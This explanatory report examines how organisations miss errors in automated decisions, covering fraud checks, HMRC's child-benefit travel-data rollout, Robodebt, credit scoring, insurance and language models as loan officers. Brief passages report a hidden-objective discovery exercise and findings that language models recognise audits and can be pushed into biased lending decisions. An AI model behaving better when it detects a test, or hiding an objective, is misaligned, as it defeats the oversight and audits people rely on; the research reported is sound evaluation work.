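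*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Participants complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring". Companies willing to share information may still be unable to, because activity logs can contain personal data that they may not legally share without consent, and a vendor may have promised its business customers to keep their information private. The report also describes an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The report mainly concerns generative AI, but a bank that buys a credit score faces much the same asymmetry.

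In the hospital survey by Huang and colleagues, about 70–80% of hospitals said they had models built by the supplier of their patient-record system. The share of hospitals that were unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who built a model will struggle to report a fault in it.

Buying from a vendor could in principle make errors easier to find, because a vendor with 50 clients could notice a rare failure that each client sees only once or twice. This works only if the clients send their outcomes back and someone at the vendor has the job of comparing them.

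### Costs that never reach the accounts

Even an organisation that could measure its errors may have little financial reason to do so. In the earlier example of a million payments, raising the threshold increased missed frauds from 100 to 400 but cut the number of honest payments flagged from 9,990 to 999. Assume that the bank blocks every flagged payment, that each missed fraud costs it $200, and that each honest payment blocked costs it $1 in handling and the customer $30 in time and trouble.

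| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost to the bank | $29,990 | $80,999 |
| Cost to honest customers | $299,700 | $29,970 |
| Total | $329,690 | $110,969 |

The bank's accounts contain only the first row, so the lower threshold looks better by about $51,000. Once the customers' losses are included, it is worse by nearly $219,000. A different estimate of the customers' trouble would change the totals, but the bank has no routine reason to make any estimate.

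Some of the cost of errors does come back to the organisation, when customers leave, regulators impose fines or courts award damages. But these losses often arrive much later and in another department's budget. Departing customers may not explain why they left, and a bank's accounts don't show the profit it would have made from a good borrower it refused. Monitoring, by contrast, costs money immediately. Rao and colleagues list expense, competitive pressure and a shortage of qualified staff among the barriers to monitoring.

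### Five factors for comparing the domains

The best way to compare fraud checks with, say, hiring would be to compare their error rates, but because of these blind spots few organisations know theirs. Five other factors are easier to establish, at least roughly:

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Volume | How many similar decisions does the system make? |
| Detection lag | How long does a new kind of error continue before the organisation notices? |
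| Harm per error | What does one wrong decision cost in money, time, health or reputation? |
| Reversibility | How much of that harm can a later correction undo? |
| Who bears the cost | Does the loss fall on the organisation or on someone else? |

How dangerous a high-volume domain is also depends on how severe its errors are and how easily they can be reversed. If a bank wrongly delays 22,500 payments by ten minutes each, customers lose 3,750 hours in total, but most of them will have forgotten the delay by the next day. One wrongly denied operation can do more damage than all those delays. Some errors are also much harder to reverse than others. A bank can refund a fee in seconds, but an employer can't easily give a rejected applicant a job that someone else has already started.

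How quickly an organisation notices an error also depends on who bears the loss. A bank will investigate its own fraud losses, often within weeks, but may never notice a loss that falls on an applicant it refused.

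## What happens when fraud checks flag the wrong people, or miss the fraud?

When a customer pays by card, her bank usually has less than a second to decide whether the payment looks fraudulent. Its software compares details such as the amount, shop, device and delivery address with her past spending and with known frauds, then gives the payment a risk score. The bank approves payments with low scores and declines those with high ones. The loan applicant's borderline case went to an underwriter, but when a payment is borderline, the bank asks the customer for more proof, such as a code sent to her phone or a fingerprint in the banking app.

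Asking customers for proof, such as a code sent to their phone, lets honest ones correct the software's mistake on the spot, which a rejected job applicant can't do. But a customer whose phone has no signal won't receive the code, and a thief can still get through by persuading the victim to read it out.

### What a declined payment doesn't reveal

If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder will probably see it on her statement and dispute it. A declined payment leaves no such evidence, because no money moves. A thief gives up, and an honest shopper may use another card or buy elsewhere, but the bank's records of the two look the same. This is the selective labels problem again, and banks can address it by approving a small random share of the payments they would otherwise block.

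Independent figures on false declines are scarce, and most published estimates come from companies that sell fraud software. One academic study, *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018), tested a new model on 1.85 million past card transactions from a large bank. The model produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, which suggests many of the bank's false alarms were avoidable. The result doesn't show how often banks in general turn away honest customers.

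Regulation partly explains the shortage. Payment firms in the European Union must report fraudulent payments to the authorities, but not how many honest payments they refuse. EU rules also let a firm skip the extra proof of identity on low-risk online card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, with stricter limits for larger payments. A firm can meet these limits with a better model or by declining more payments, because a refused payment can't count as fraud and turning away honest customers barely affects the rate.

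### Fraud that victims report late

Even for approved payments, the bank has to wait to find out which were fraudulent. Suppose it lets through 1,000 frauds every month. Victims report 400 of them by the end of the same month, 750 by the end of the next, 900 a month later and all 1,000 a month after that. At the end of April, the bank's records will show 1,000 frauds for January, 900 for February, 750 for March and 400 for April. A manager who plotted these numbers would see fraud falling by 60%, although the actual number of frauds had stayed the same. If the bank had introduced a new model in March, the manager would credit it with the fall.

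Analysts can compare months fairly by counting only the frauds reported within a fixed time of each payment, such as 30 days. Late reports still cause a problem when developers retrain the model. If they retrain at the end of April and treat every undisputed payment as honest, they mislabel 600 of April's frauds. If they wait three months for complete data, the training data will lack examples of the newest kinds of fraud.

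Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, call this wait verification latency. Investigators quickly check a few of the most suspicious payments, but it takes longer to learn which of the rest were fraudulent. The researchers got better results by training a separate model on each group and combining the two models than by training one model on all the data, because the payments that investigators check are not typical.

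### Travel records and child benefit

A British attempt to find ineligible benefit claimants went wrong in a similar way, and auditors have documented it unusually well. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but some don't tell HMRC. It may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million of child benefit to fraud and error of all kinds in 2024–25, or 2% of what it paid out.

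The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these parents. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which matched them with the passenger lists that airlines submit before flights. The Home Office returned the names of people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

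Both departments knew that the lists could not prove where anyone lived. The lists included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it. They also covered only air travel, so a parent who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.

HMRC ran a pilot in 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 claimants and investigated 4,183 matches. Experienced staff first looked each person up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped 527 who evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC then suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them to prove they lived in the country. It found 61% of them ineligible and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

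Based on these results, HMRC forecast that a national programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3. HMRC also took the 61% as support for stopping payments before asking questions, although the other 39%, or 1,411 claimants, had been eligible all along.

### What changed before the wider rollout

The wider programme began in August 2025 with three changes. HMRC used temporary staff because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time. It judged the payroll check too difficult for the temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped. It also began sending a longer, untested letter, with 14 pages and more than 70 questions, to anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably most of those affected.

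The third change was an accident. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The longer period made the match more likely to pick up, for example, parents whose child was born after they had come back.

Staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop. No senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and nobody formally assessed what removing the payroll check would do. According to *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, an article by the Northern Irish investigative news site The Detail, officials thought appeals could correct errors.

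HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then expanded quickly before it had results from the early cases, reaching 5,240 in a single week in October. By the end of September, it had opened almost 6,000 enquiries. It made its first decisions on eligibility in October, according to a letter from its chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026).

By mid-October, calls from claimants and press reports had made the problem clear. HMRC still opened another 9,839 enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October. It stopped at the end of the month, after suspending payments to 23,794 claimants, and deferred roughly 14,700 more matches.

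HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had made each suspension. But after the payroll check was dropped, the remaining checks before suspension, such as whether the claimant had died, removed only 5% of the matches, so for nearly everyone else the match effectively determined whether payments stopped.

The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes a single parent in east Yorkshire who HMRC believed had moved to Spain. She had no passport and had never been there. She thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until a payment failed to arrive. Another woman had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

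Northern Ireland had a particular problem because many residents fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border with no passport checks. In PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), an HMRC director suggests the pilot included too few Northern Ireland cases, probably about 140, to reveal the problem.

That explanation is hard to accept. The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left. If the error rate there had matched the rest of the pilot, about 59 of the 129 would have been wrongly flagged, not 101. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the sample was big enough to show the problem to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately. In the wider rollout, Marks reports,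 744 of 826 claimants there were eligible.

### How many people did HMRC wrongly suspect?

The published figures vary widely because they cover different groups at different times. The 63% that newspapers quoted comes from *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister's written answer to a parliamentary question.

| Date of the count | Who is counted | Published share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
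| Pilot, March–December 2024 | 4,183 matches investigated | 46% eligible or removed by the payroll check | National Audit Office |
| 30 November 2025 | 23,794 enquiries, 7,781 still open | 63% eligible | Tomlinson |
| End of December 2025 | The same 23,794, about 5,600 still open | 71% eligible | PublicTechnology |
| April 2026 | The same 23,794, 628 still open | 59% eligible or cleared by the payroll check, 38% ineligible | National Audit Office |
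| 27 July 2026 | About 23,700 closed cases | 39% ineligible, and so 61% eligible | Marks |

The figures moved partly because of the order in which HMRC closed cases. Parents living in the UK wanted their money back and replied quickly, while people who really had moved abroad often never replied, so HMRC decided their cases last. According to Marks, 8% of the cases closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 41% of those closed by the end of February. As with late-reported card fraud, early figures made fraud look rarer than it was.

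The 63% and 71% were also wrong. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises an earlier letter in which Marks explained that HMRC had mistakenly counted cases it had assessed but never opened. The corrected number of eligible claimants at the end of December is about 12,800, not 17,048, which lowers the 71% to 54%.

Even the latest figure may be too high or too low. HMRC ended the benefit of people who didn't reply, and some have since proved that they were eligible, which is why the number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July. But HMRC also let many people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and the auditors think this probably made the check easier to pass. The final share of ineligible claimants will still probably stay close to 39%. HMRC had expected 64%, according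 to an internal document that The Detail obtained and described in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

Restoring the payroll check at the start would have prevented only some of the harm. When HMRC finally ran a simpler version in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 people. Another 8,829 eligible claimants had to prove their case in other ways. The National Audit Office appears to count only this second group when it tells the press that "over 8000" genuine claimants lost payments.

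### What the programme saved, and how it restarted

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. Savings fell short because HMRC found an estimated 9,500 ineligible claims, fewer than half the 20,475 it had expected. The saving per ineligible claim was about £6,300, almost exactly as forecast.

The forecast return of 14:1 compares money saved with what HMRC spends, so it leaves out the week a parent loses to chasing bank statements and doctors' letters. Complaints are also a poor measure of the harm to claimants. HMRC pointed out that complaints about its child benefit checks had stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. But it offered compensation only to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and many people who get their money back will not claim for the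 trouble it caused them.

Even so, the programme probably did more good than harm in purely financial terms. If each of the 14,400 wrongful suspensions cost the family the equivalent of £1,000, which seems high for most of them, the total would be £14.4 million, well below £60 million. The better criticism is that HMRC could have asked its questions before stopping the payments, which would have spared most of the eligible families a suspension. An average family receives roughly £170 a month in child benefit, so paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost only about £1.6 million, some of it recoverable.

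This is more or less what HMRC now does. It restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, and it gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments. It again checks payroll records at the start, uses travel data that include ferries and trains, and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travel to Ireland. Marks reports that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, and that the claimant was ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share could still change a good deal because so many cases are open. He also expects the programme to save less than the £350 million that the government announced in 2024.

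"It's right that HMRC seeks new ways to tackle fraud and error," said Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office. In its report, his office urges HMRC not to let its experience with the travel records deter it. That seems fair, because 9,300 claimants really were ineligible, and HMRC's older methods had not reliably found people who moved abroad without saying so.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal

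HMRC noticed its mistake within about three months. In three earlier cases, governments also made people disprove computer-generated accusations, and kept doing so for years.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had truthfully reported earning nothing. People often had to find payslips from years before to clear themselves.

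A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that such averages could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and kept using the averages in other cases. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. When records conflicted, the software sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. Some people found out only when the state seized their tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them.

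The Dutch tax authority demanded that thousands of parents repay their entire childcare benefit, in many cases tens of thousands of euros, over minor errors such as a missing signature. From 2013 it chose which applications to check using a risk model that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Most parents who appealed lost, because until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the rule that a small error meant repaying the whole benefit. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017, but the government did not resign over the scandal until January 2021.

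The Dutch and Australian cases are a warning to organisations that rely on appeals to correct their software. In Australia the appeals succeeded but changed nothing for anyone else, and in the Netherlands the judges applied the same harsh rule as the officials.

### Denmark's unchecked refunds

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, made the opposite error by asking claimants to prove almost nothing. Danish companies paid 27% of each dividend to SKAT as tax, and some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, could claim the money back. From 2012, traders exploited this with "cum-ex" deals, in which a buyer agrees to purchase shares before a dividend but receives them afterwards. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, explains that these deals obscure who owned the shares when the company paid the dividend, so two parties can reclaim a tax that was paid only once.

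In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and many others* (2025), the English Commercial Court examined 4,170 refund claims that SKAT had paid between mid-2012 and mid-2015. The claims totalled almost 12.1 billion kroner, or about £1.4 billion, and none was valid under Danish tax law.

Dechert describes the process as largely automated. SKAT paid claims that arrived in the correct form, without meaningfully checking whether their contents were true. An employee handled the claims, but his job did not require him to analyse them, so his review was clearly nominal.

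The 4,170 claims averaged about £335,000 each and came in at about 27 a week, too few for volume to be an excuse. Six people, each spending a full working day on one claim, could have checked them all, although SKAT would have had to check its valid claims too.

SKAT kept paying the refunds for three years, even though it bore the loss. Sanjay Shah, the trader at the centre of the affair, later compared the system to a street sign saying "please help yourself". A bank learns of card fraud because the cardholder loses money and complains. In this case nobody outside the Danish state had lost money, and the people receiving the refunds had every reason to keep quiet.

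SKAT sued Shah and many others in London for fraud and lost. To win, it had to prove that false statements in the claims had misled it into paying. The judge found that SKAT's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and that the statements it complained of had not misled it. He still found Shah dishonest in various ways, and a Danish court has convicted Shah.

According to Dechert, English law accepts that a computer system can rely on a statement even if no person reads it, but the organisation must show that it designed the system to depend on that statement being true. SKAT produced no such evidence. Other organisations that automate payments may therefore lose money and fail to recover it in court if they cannot explain what their software checks. The Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027.

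## What do lenders and insurers never learn about the people they turn down or overcharge?

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a bank that blocks a legitimate payment may hear from the customer within minutes. Overcharging is easier to detect because the company has a record of what customers paid and what they cost, but only for those who accepted the price, not for those who went elsewhere.

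### From a credit file to a cut-off

Most lenders start with data from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. A credit file typically lists a person's accounts, the age and balance of each account, any missed payments and recent applications for credit. Developers use the files of past borrowers to fit a model that predicts default, which often means falling at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

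The bureau then converts the predicted probability into points. Suppose 600 points mean odds of repayment of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, and each additional 20 points doubles the odds. Then 620 points mean 18 to 1 (about 95%) and 580 mean 4.5 to 1 (about 82%). Lenders normally choose their own cut-offs. However, in a 2023 case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

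The cut-off depends on what a lender gains from a good loan and loses on a bad one. If it earns a margin *M* on a loan that the customer repays and makes a loss *L* on a default, it breaks even when the probability of repayment is

$$p^{*} = \frac{L}{L + M}$$

With a margin of $400 and a loss of $3,600, the cut-off is a 3,600 / 4,000, or 90%, chance of repayment. If the lender raised its price to make the margin $900, the cut-off would fall to 80%. This is why some lenders accept riskier applicants and charge them more, though the higher price may cause some defaults.

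The table shows what happens if the lender approves 1,000 similar applicants at the original price:

| Share who repay | Earned on good loans | Lost on bad loans | Profit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 88% | $352,000 | $432,000 | −$80,000 |
| 90% | $360,000 | $360,000 | $0 |
| 93% | $372,000 | $252,000 | $120,000 |

If 88% of the 1,000 applicants would repay, refusing them all is the right business decision, even though 880 are good borrowers. A model can therefore be accurate even when the lender refuses people who would have repaid. The model is at fault if it predicts that 88% would repay when 93% would, and the lender then gives up $120,000 by refusing them.

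### Guessing how declined applicants would have done

Lenders have long tried to work around selective labels by estimating how declined applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. An analyst might assume that declined applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with similar scores, or two or three times as often. The right figure depends on why staff declined them, which the data may not show, as with the unrecorded letters from employers.

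*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) notes that staff may, for example, reject applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt, even if their scorecard result is favourable. When decisions depend on information missing from the data, reject inference (estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid) relies entirely on expert judgement. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that nobody can then test whether the model is appropriate.

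If a lender fully automates its decisions and keeps every input its software used, the reasons for those decisions are no longer hidden. But the lender then has no borrowers from below the cut-off, so it must extrapolate from safer borrowers to estimate how the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

One way to use the lender's own data looks more promising. Suppose people with a landline repay more often than others with the same records, and the lender ignores landlines. If its staff are picking good borrowers in a way the records don't show, people with landlines will be over-represented among those accepted. The size of the imbalance then shows how well the staff are choosing. Statisticians call such a characteristic a shadow variable. It must predict repayment but have no influence of its own on the lender's decision.

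Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for a shadow variable in a German bank's records. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. In 2013 he and two colleagues had analysed the same data using the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address. That number had almost no effect on acceptance, but he now finds that it had almost no relation to default either. Its test statistic was 0.33, far below the customary minimum of 10.

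The 2013 estimate implied that, among applicants with identical records, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for those who would repay. Bücker finds the data compatible with any multiple from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he does not claim that even this range is exact.

None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked, and he found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to the US lender Lending Club. He argues that a scorecard built to predict default uses whatever predicts default, so any characteristic informative enough to check the lender's decisions has already influenced them. He proves this for a lender whose score is the best possible within its class of models. An exception is a characteristic whose effect the scorecard cannot represent, such as one where very high and very low values both mean higher risk but the scorecard allows only a straight line.

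Bücker also makes a modest allowance for hidden reasons behind the bank's acceptance decisions. He lets good applicants be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same records. Without this allowance, nine factors seemed to be significantly related to repayment among existing customers. With it, only membership of the lowest credit-bureau class still had a clear direction.

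To do better, a lender needs evidence from outside its normal process. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data on loans that the German lender Kreditech had granted without scoring the customers.

### Scores that are less accurate for some people

A low score can mean that a borrower is risky, or that the lender has too little information to tell. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have an 81% chance, and a lender approves only those it scores at 90% or higher. If their credit files are detailed enough to tell the two halves apart, the lender approves the safer 500. If the files are nearly empty, the best estimate for everyone is the average, 88%. That estimate is right on average, but the lender refuses all 1,000 applicants, including the 500 safer ones.

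This kind of noise hurts safe applicants when their group's average falls below the cut-off, and mainly helps risky applicants when the average is above it.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the noise in a widely used American credit score, VantageScore 3.0. They combined the anonymised credit files of 50 million consumers with data on property, income and ethnicity. To estimate whether rejected mortgage applicants would have defaulted, they checked whether the applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years. Nearly all the rejected applicants had other debts of this kind. Among people who did get a mortgage, default on other debts was a good predictor of default on the mortgage.

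They judged the score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson found that differences in the number of accounts in applicants' credit files, the type of accounts and past defaults accounted for roughly half of the accuracy gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson also tested whether the gap arose because developers had fitted the model mainly to white and richer borrowers. They tried training separate models for each group and giving the groups equal weight, but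 neither change made much difference, even with modern machine learning.

Estimating the effect on lending required knowing how often people just above the cut-off defaulted. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to borrowers at the margin, so if a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the default rate among those borrowers is 30%. The actual rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so lenders did not seem to hold minority applicants to a stricter standard.

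They then built a model of the mortgage market in which the standard deviation of the noise in applicants' scores was about 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In the model, making the scores equally precise would raise the minority approval rate by eight percentage points, closing about half of the gap. For low-income applicants, the gain would be only 0.8 points. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the estimates depend on a simplified model of lenders and on guessing ethnicity from names and addresses. The direct comparison of accuracy is more reliable.

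Thin files can also create a feedback loop. When lenders refuse someone because she has too little credit history, she doesn't get the loan that would have added to it, so her next application has the same problem.

### Borrowers who pay too much

When a lender sets prices by risk, a wrong score can lead to a high price instead of a refusal. The lender then sees the repayments and can check them against the model's predictions for each group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, using about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Loans to men and to Black borrowers therefore earned lower profits, which suggests that these groups got relatively favourable prices.

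Coots and colleagues show that adding race and gender to the model would correct the errors, but lenders leave these characteristics out to comply with fair-lending law. Ignoring gender treats applicants identically on paper, but it is unfair to women, who pay for a higher default risk than they pose. Adding race and gender would also probably raise prices for Black borrowers. The audit covers only loans that people took out, so it cannot show how many women saw a high price and left.

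### What Earnest allegedly failed to test

A lender can run some checks without knowing who would have repaid. For example, it can check whether its model approves one group much less often than another using only its own decisions and each applicant's group. If it isn't allowed to ask applicants which group they belong to, it can estimate this from their names and addresses.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the student-loan company Earnest failed even to test its models for disparate impact, which is when a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. A model trained to copy past decisions will treat a wrongful refusal as a correct answer.

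One input to Earnest's student loan underwriting algorithm was the average default rate at the applicant's college. Two graduates with the same income and credit history could get different offers because of how their classmates had repaid, and Massachusetts said that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest had used algorithmic underwriting since 2014, so such problems could have affected applicants for up to 11 years before the settlement.

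US lenders must give reasons to the applicants they refuse, and the state alleged that some of Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate. An applicant who gets the wrong reason can't tell the lender which fact it got wrong. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, and report regularly to the state. The case was settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

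### Language models as loan officers

Language models are not yet standard tools for scoring loans. They typically predict default from tables of figures less well than established models do (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*). Lenders are more likely to use them to extract information from documents and pass it to an ordinary scoring model, where any extraction errors would affect the score.

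Researchers have mainly tested whether language models treat applicants differently by race, and the results conflict. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race, either stated outright or implied through names and locations. Several generations of models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants, especially on risky loans. In an earlier version of the study, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate from GPT-4, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. Instructing the model not to be biased reduced the gap considerably.

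*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also found gaps in the interest rates from five open models when the prompt stated the applicant's race. The gaps were generally smaller when the prompt contained more details about the loan.

Two newer studies found no such gap. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but don't speak for it, gave models 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The models approved both groups at the same rate. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about lending, hiring and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The order in which they listed candidates had as large an effect as any demographic trait they tested.

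Newer models may really be fairer, but the tests also differ in how they signal race and in the decision the model has to make. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always identified a transparent audit as one, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the models still represented race internally. Artificially strengthening that signal partway through the computation flipped nearly all decisions in some conditions. They also had another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and the resulting prompts produced substantial bias against Black applicants without explicitly asking for it. A lender that passes an audit and then edits its prompt therefore needs to test again.

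### Insurance prices

Insurance underwriting means deciding whom to cover and at what price. A car insurer, for example, estimates how often a driver will claim and how much each claim will cost, then adds its expenses and profit. A driver with a 5% yearly chance of a $6,000 claim has an expected cost of $300, for which the insurer might charge $400. If its model wrongly puts the chance at 8%, the same percentage markup raises the price to $640.

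A driver who pays the $640 gives the insurer very little evidence of the mistake, since she will most likely make no claim whether or not the price is right. Among 1,000 similar drivers, about 50 would claim instead of the expected 80, and an analyst who looked at this group separately would probably notice. But many of these drivers will buy from a cheaper rival, so the insurer that overcharged them won't see their claims records.

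Surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, found that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI or were interested in it, Hilton reports in *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*. Of the 93 health insurers surveyed, 84% already used it, according to *2025 NAIC Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

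These percentages are hard to compare. The life survey counted generalized linear models, a statistical method that insurers have long used for pricing, but the car and home surveys did not (NAIC, 2023). Life insurers therefore reported less AI use even though their survey defined AI more broadly. The percentages also cover everything from marketing to claims, and they do not show whether anybody paid an unfair price.

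In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared car premiums with accident costs in four US states. Some large insurers charged as much as 30% more in mostly minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar costs. Insurers objected that the comparison used average costs across companies, not each company's own. The objection is reasonable, but outsiders can't settle it without the insurers' data.

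In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority found that home and motor insurers raised prices for customers unlikely to switch. It estimated that six million policyholders would have saved £1.2 billion in 2018 if they had paid the average price for their risk, and it banned the practice from 2022. The insurers' models were working as intended, because the insurers counted the overcharging as profit.

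### Tenant screening

Landlords buy similar scores to choose tenants. In 2021 Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, through which a public agency would pay much of her rent. Software from SafeRent gave her a low score, and the management company turned her down. She offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals. In a class action, she and other applicants argued that SafeRent relied on credit history while ignoring the vouchers, and so discriminated against Black and Hispanic tenants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless independent experts validated the score.

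### The case for automated underwriting

Loan officers don't learn how rejected applicants would have done either, and there is good evidence that software chooses borrowers better. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) estimated that automated credit scoring raised an American car-finance company's profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. It screened out risky borrowers and let the company offer larger loans to safe ones. In a later experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, a car lender randomly assigned applications to software or human underwriters, and the software's loans were about 10% more profitable. Profit on completed loans doesn't show which method wrongly refused more people, but the gains are large, and competition may pass some of them on to borrowers. Software also costs far less per application, which makes small loans worth offering.

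Automated underwriting may also widen access. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority applicants were less likely to get a mortgage than otherwise identical white applicants, even from the same loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of the racial gap in refusals to differences in risk, such as credit scores and debt. A gap of one or two percentage points remains, and the paper attributes at least part of it to risk factors that researchers can't observe directly. If that is right, replacing loan officers with automated underwriting would remove less discrimination than its supporters hope.

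The number of wrongful refusals also depends on what information the software receives. When Blattner and Nelson simulated a mortgage market in which lenders used only the credit score, wrongful refusals rose most among minority and low-income applicants. Lenders now also collect other information, such as income and existing debts, which partly makes up for a thin credit file. A lender that dropped this information to speed up decisions would lose that benefit.

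## What happens when software decides which insurance claims to pay?

When a policyholder makes a claim, the insurer has to decide whether the policy covers it and how much to pay. Insurers use software for this in three main ways: to pay straightforward claims at once, to pick out claims for denial, and to predict how much care a patient should need.

Errors in the first use are easy to correct. The software checks that the policy is in force, that it covers the treatment or repair, and that the amount is normal, then pays the claim. Claims that fail these checks go to an employee, so the worst a customer normally faces is the usual wait. If the software pays a claim by mistake, the insurer loses money, but the payment is recorded in its accounts, where an auditor can find it.

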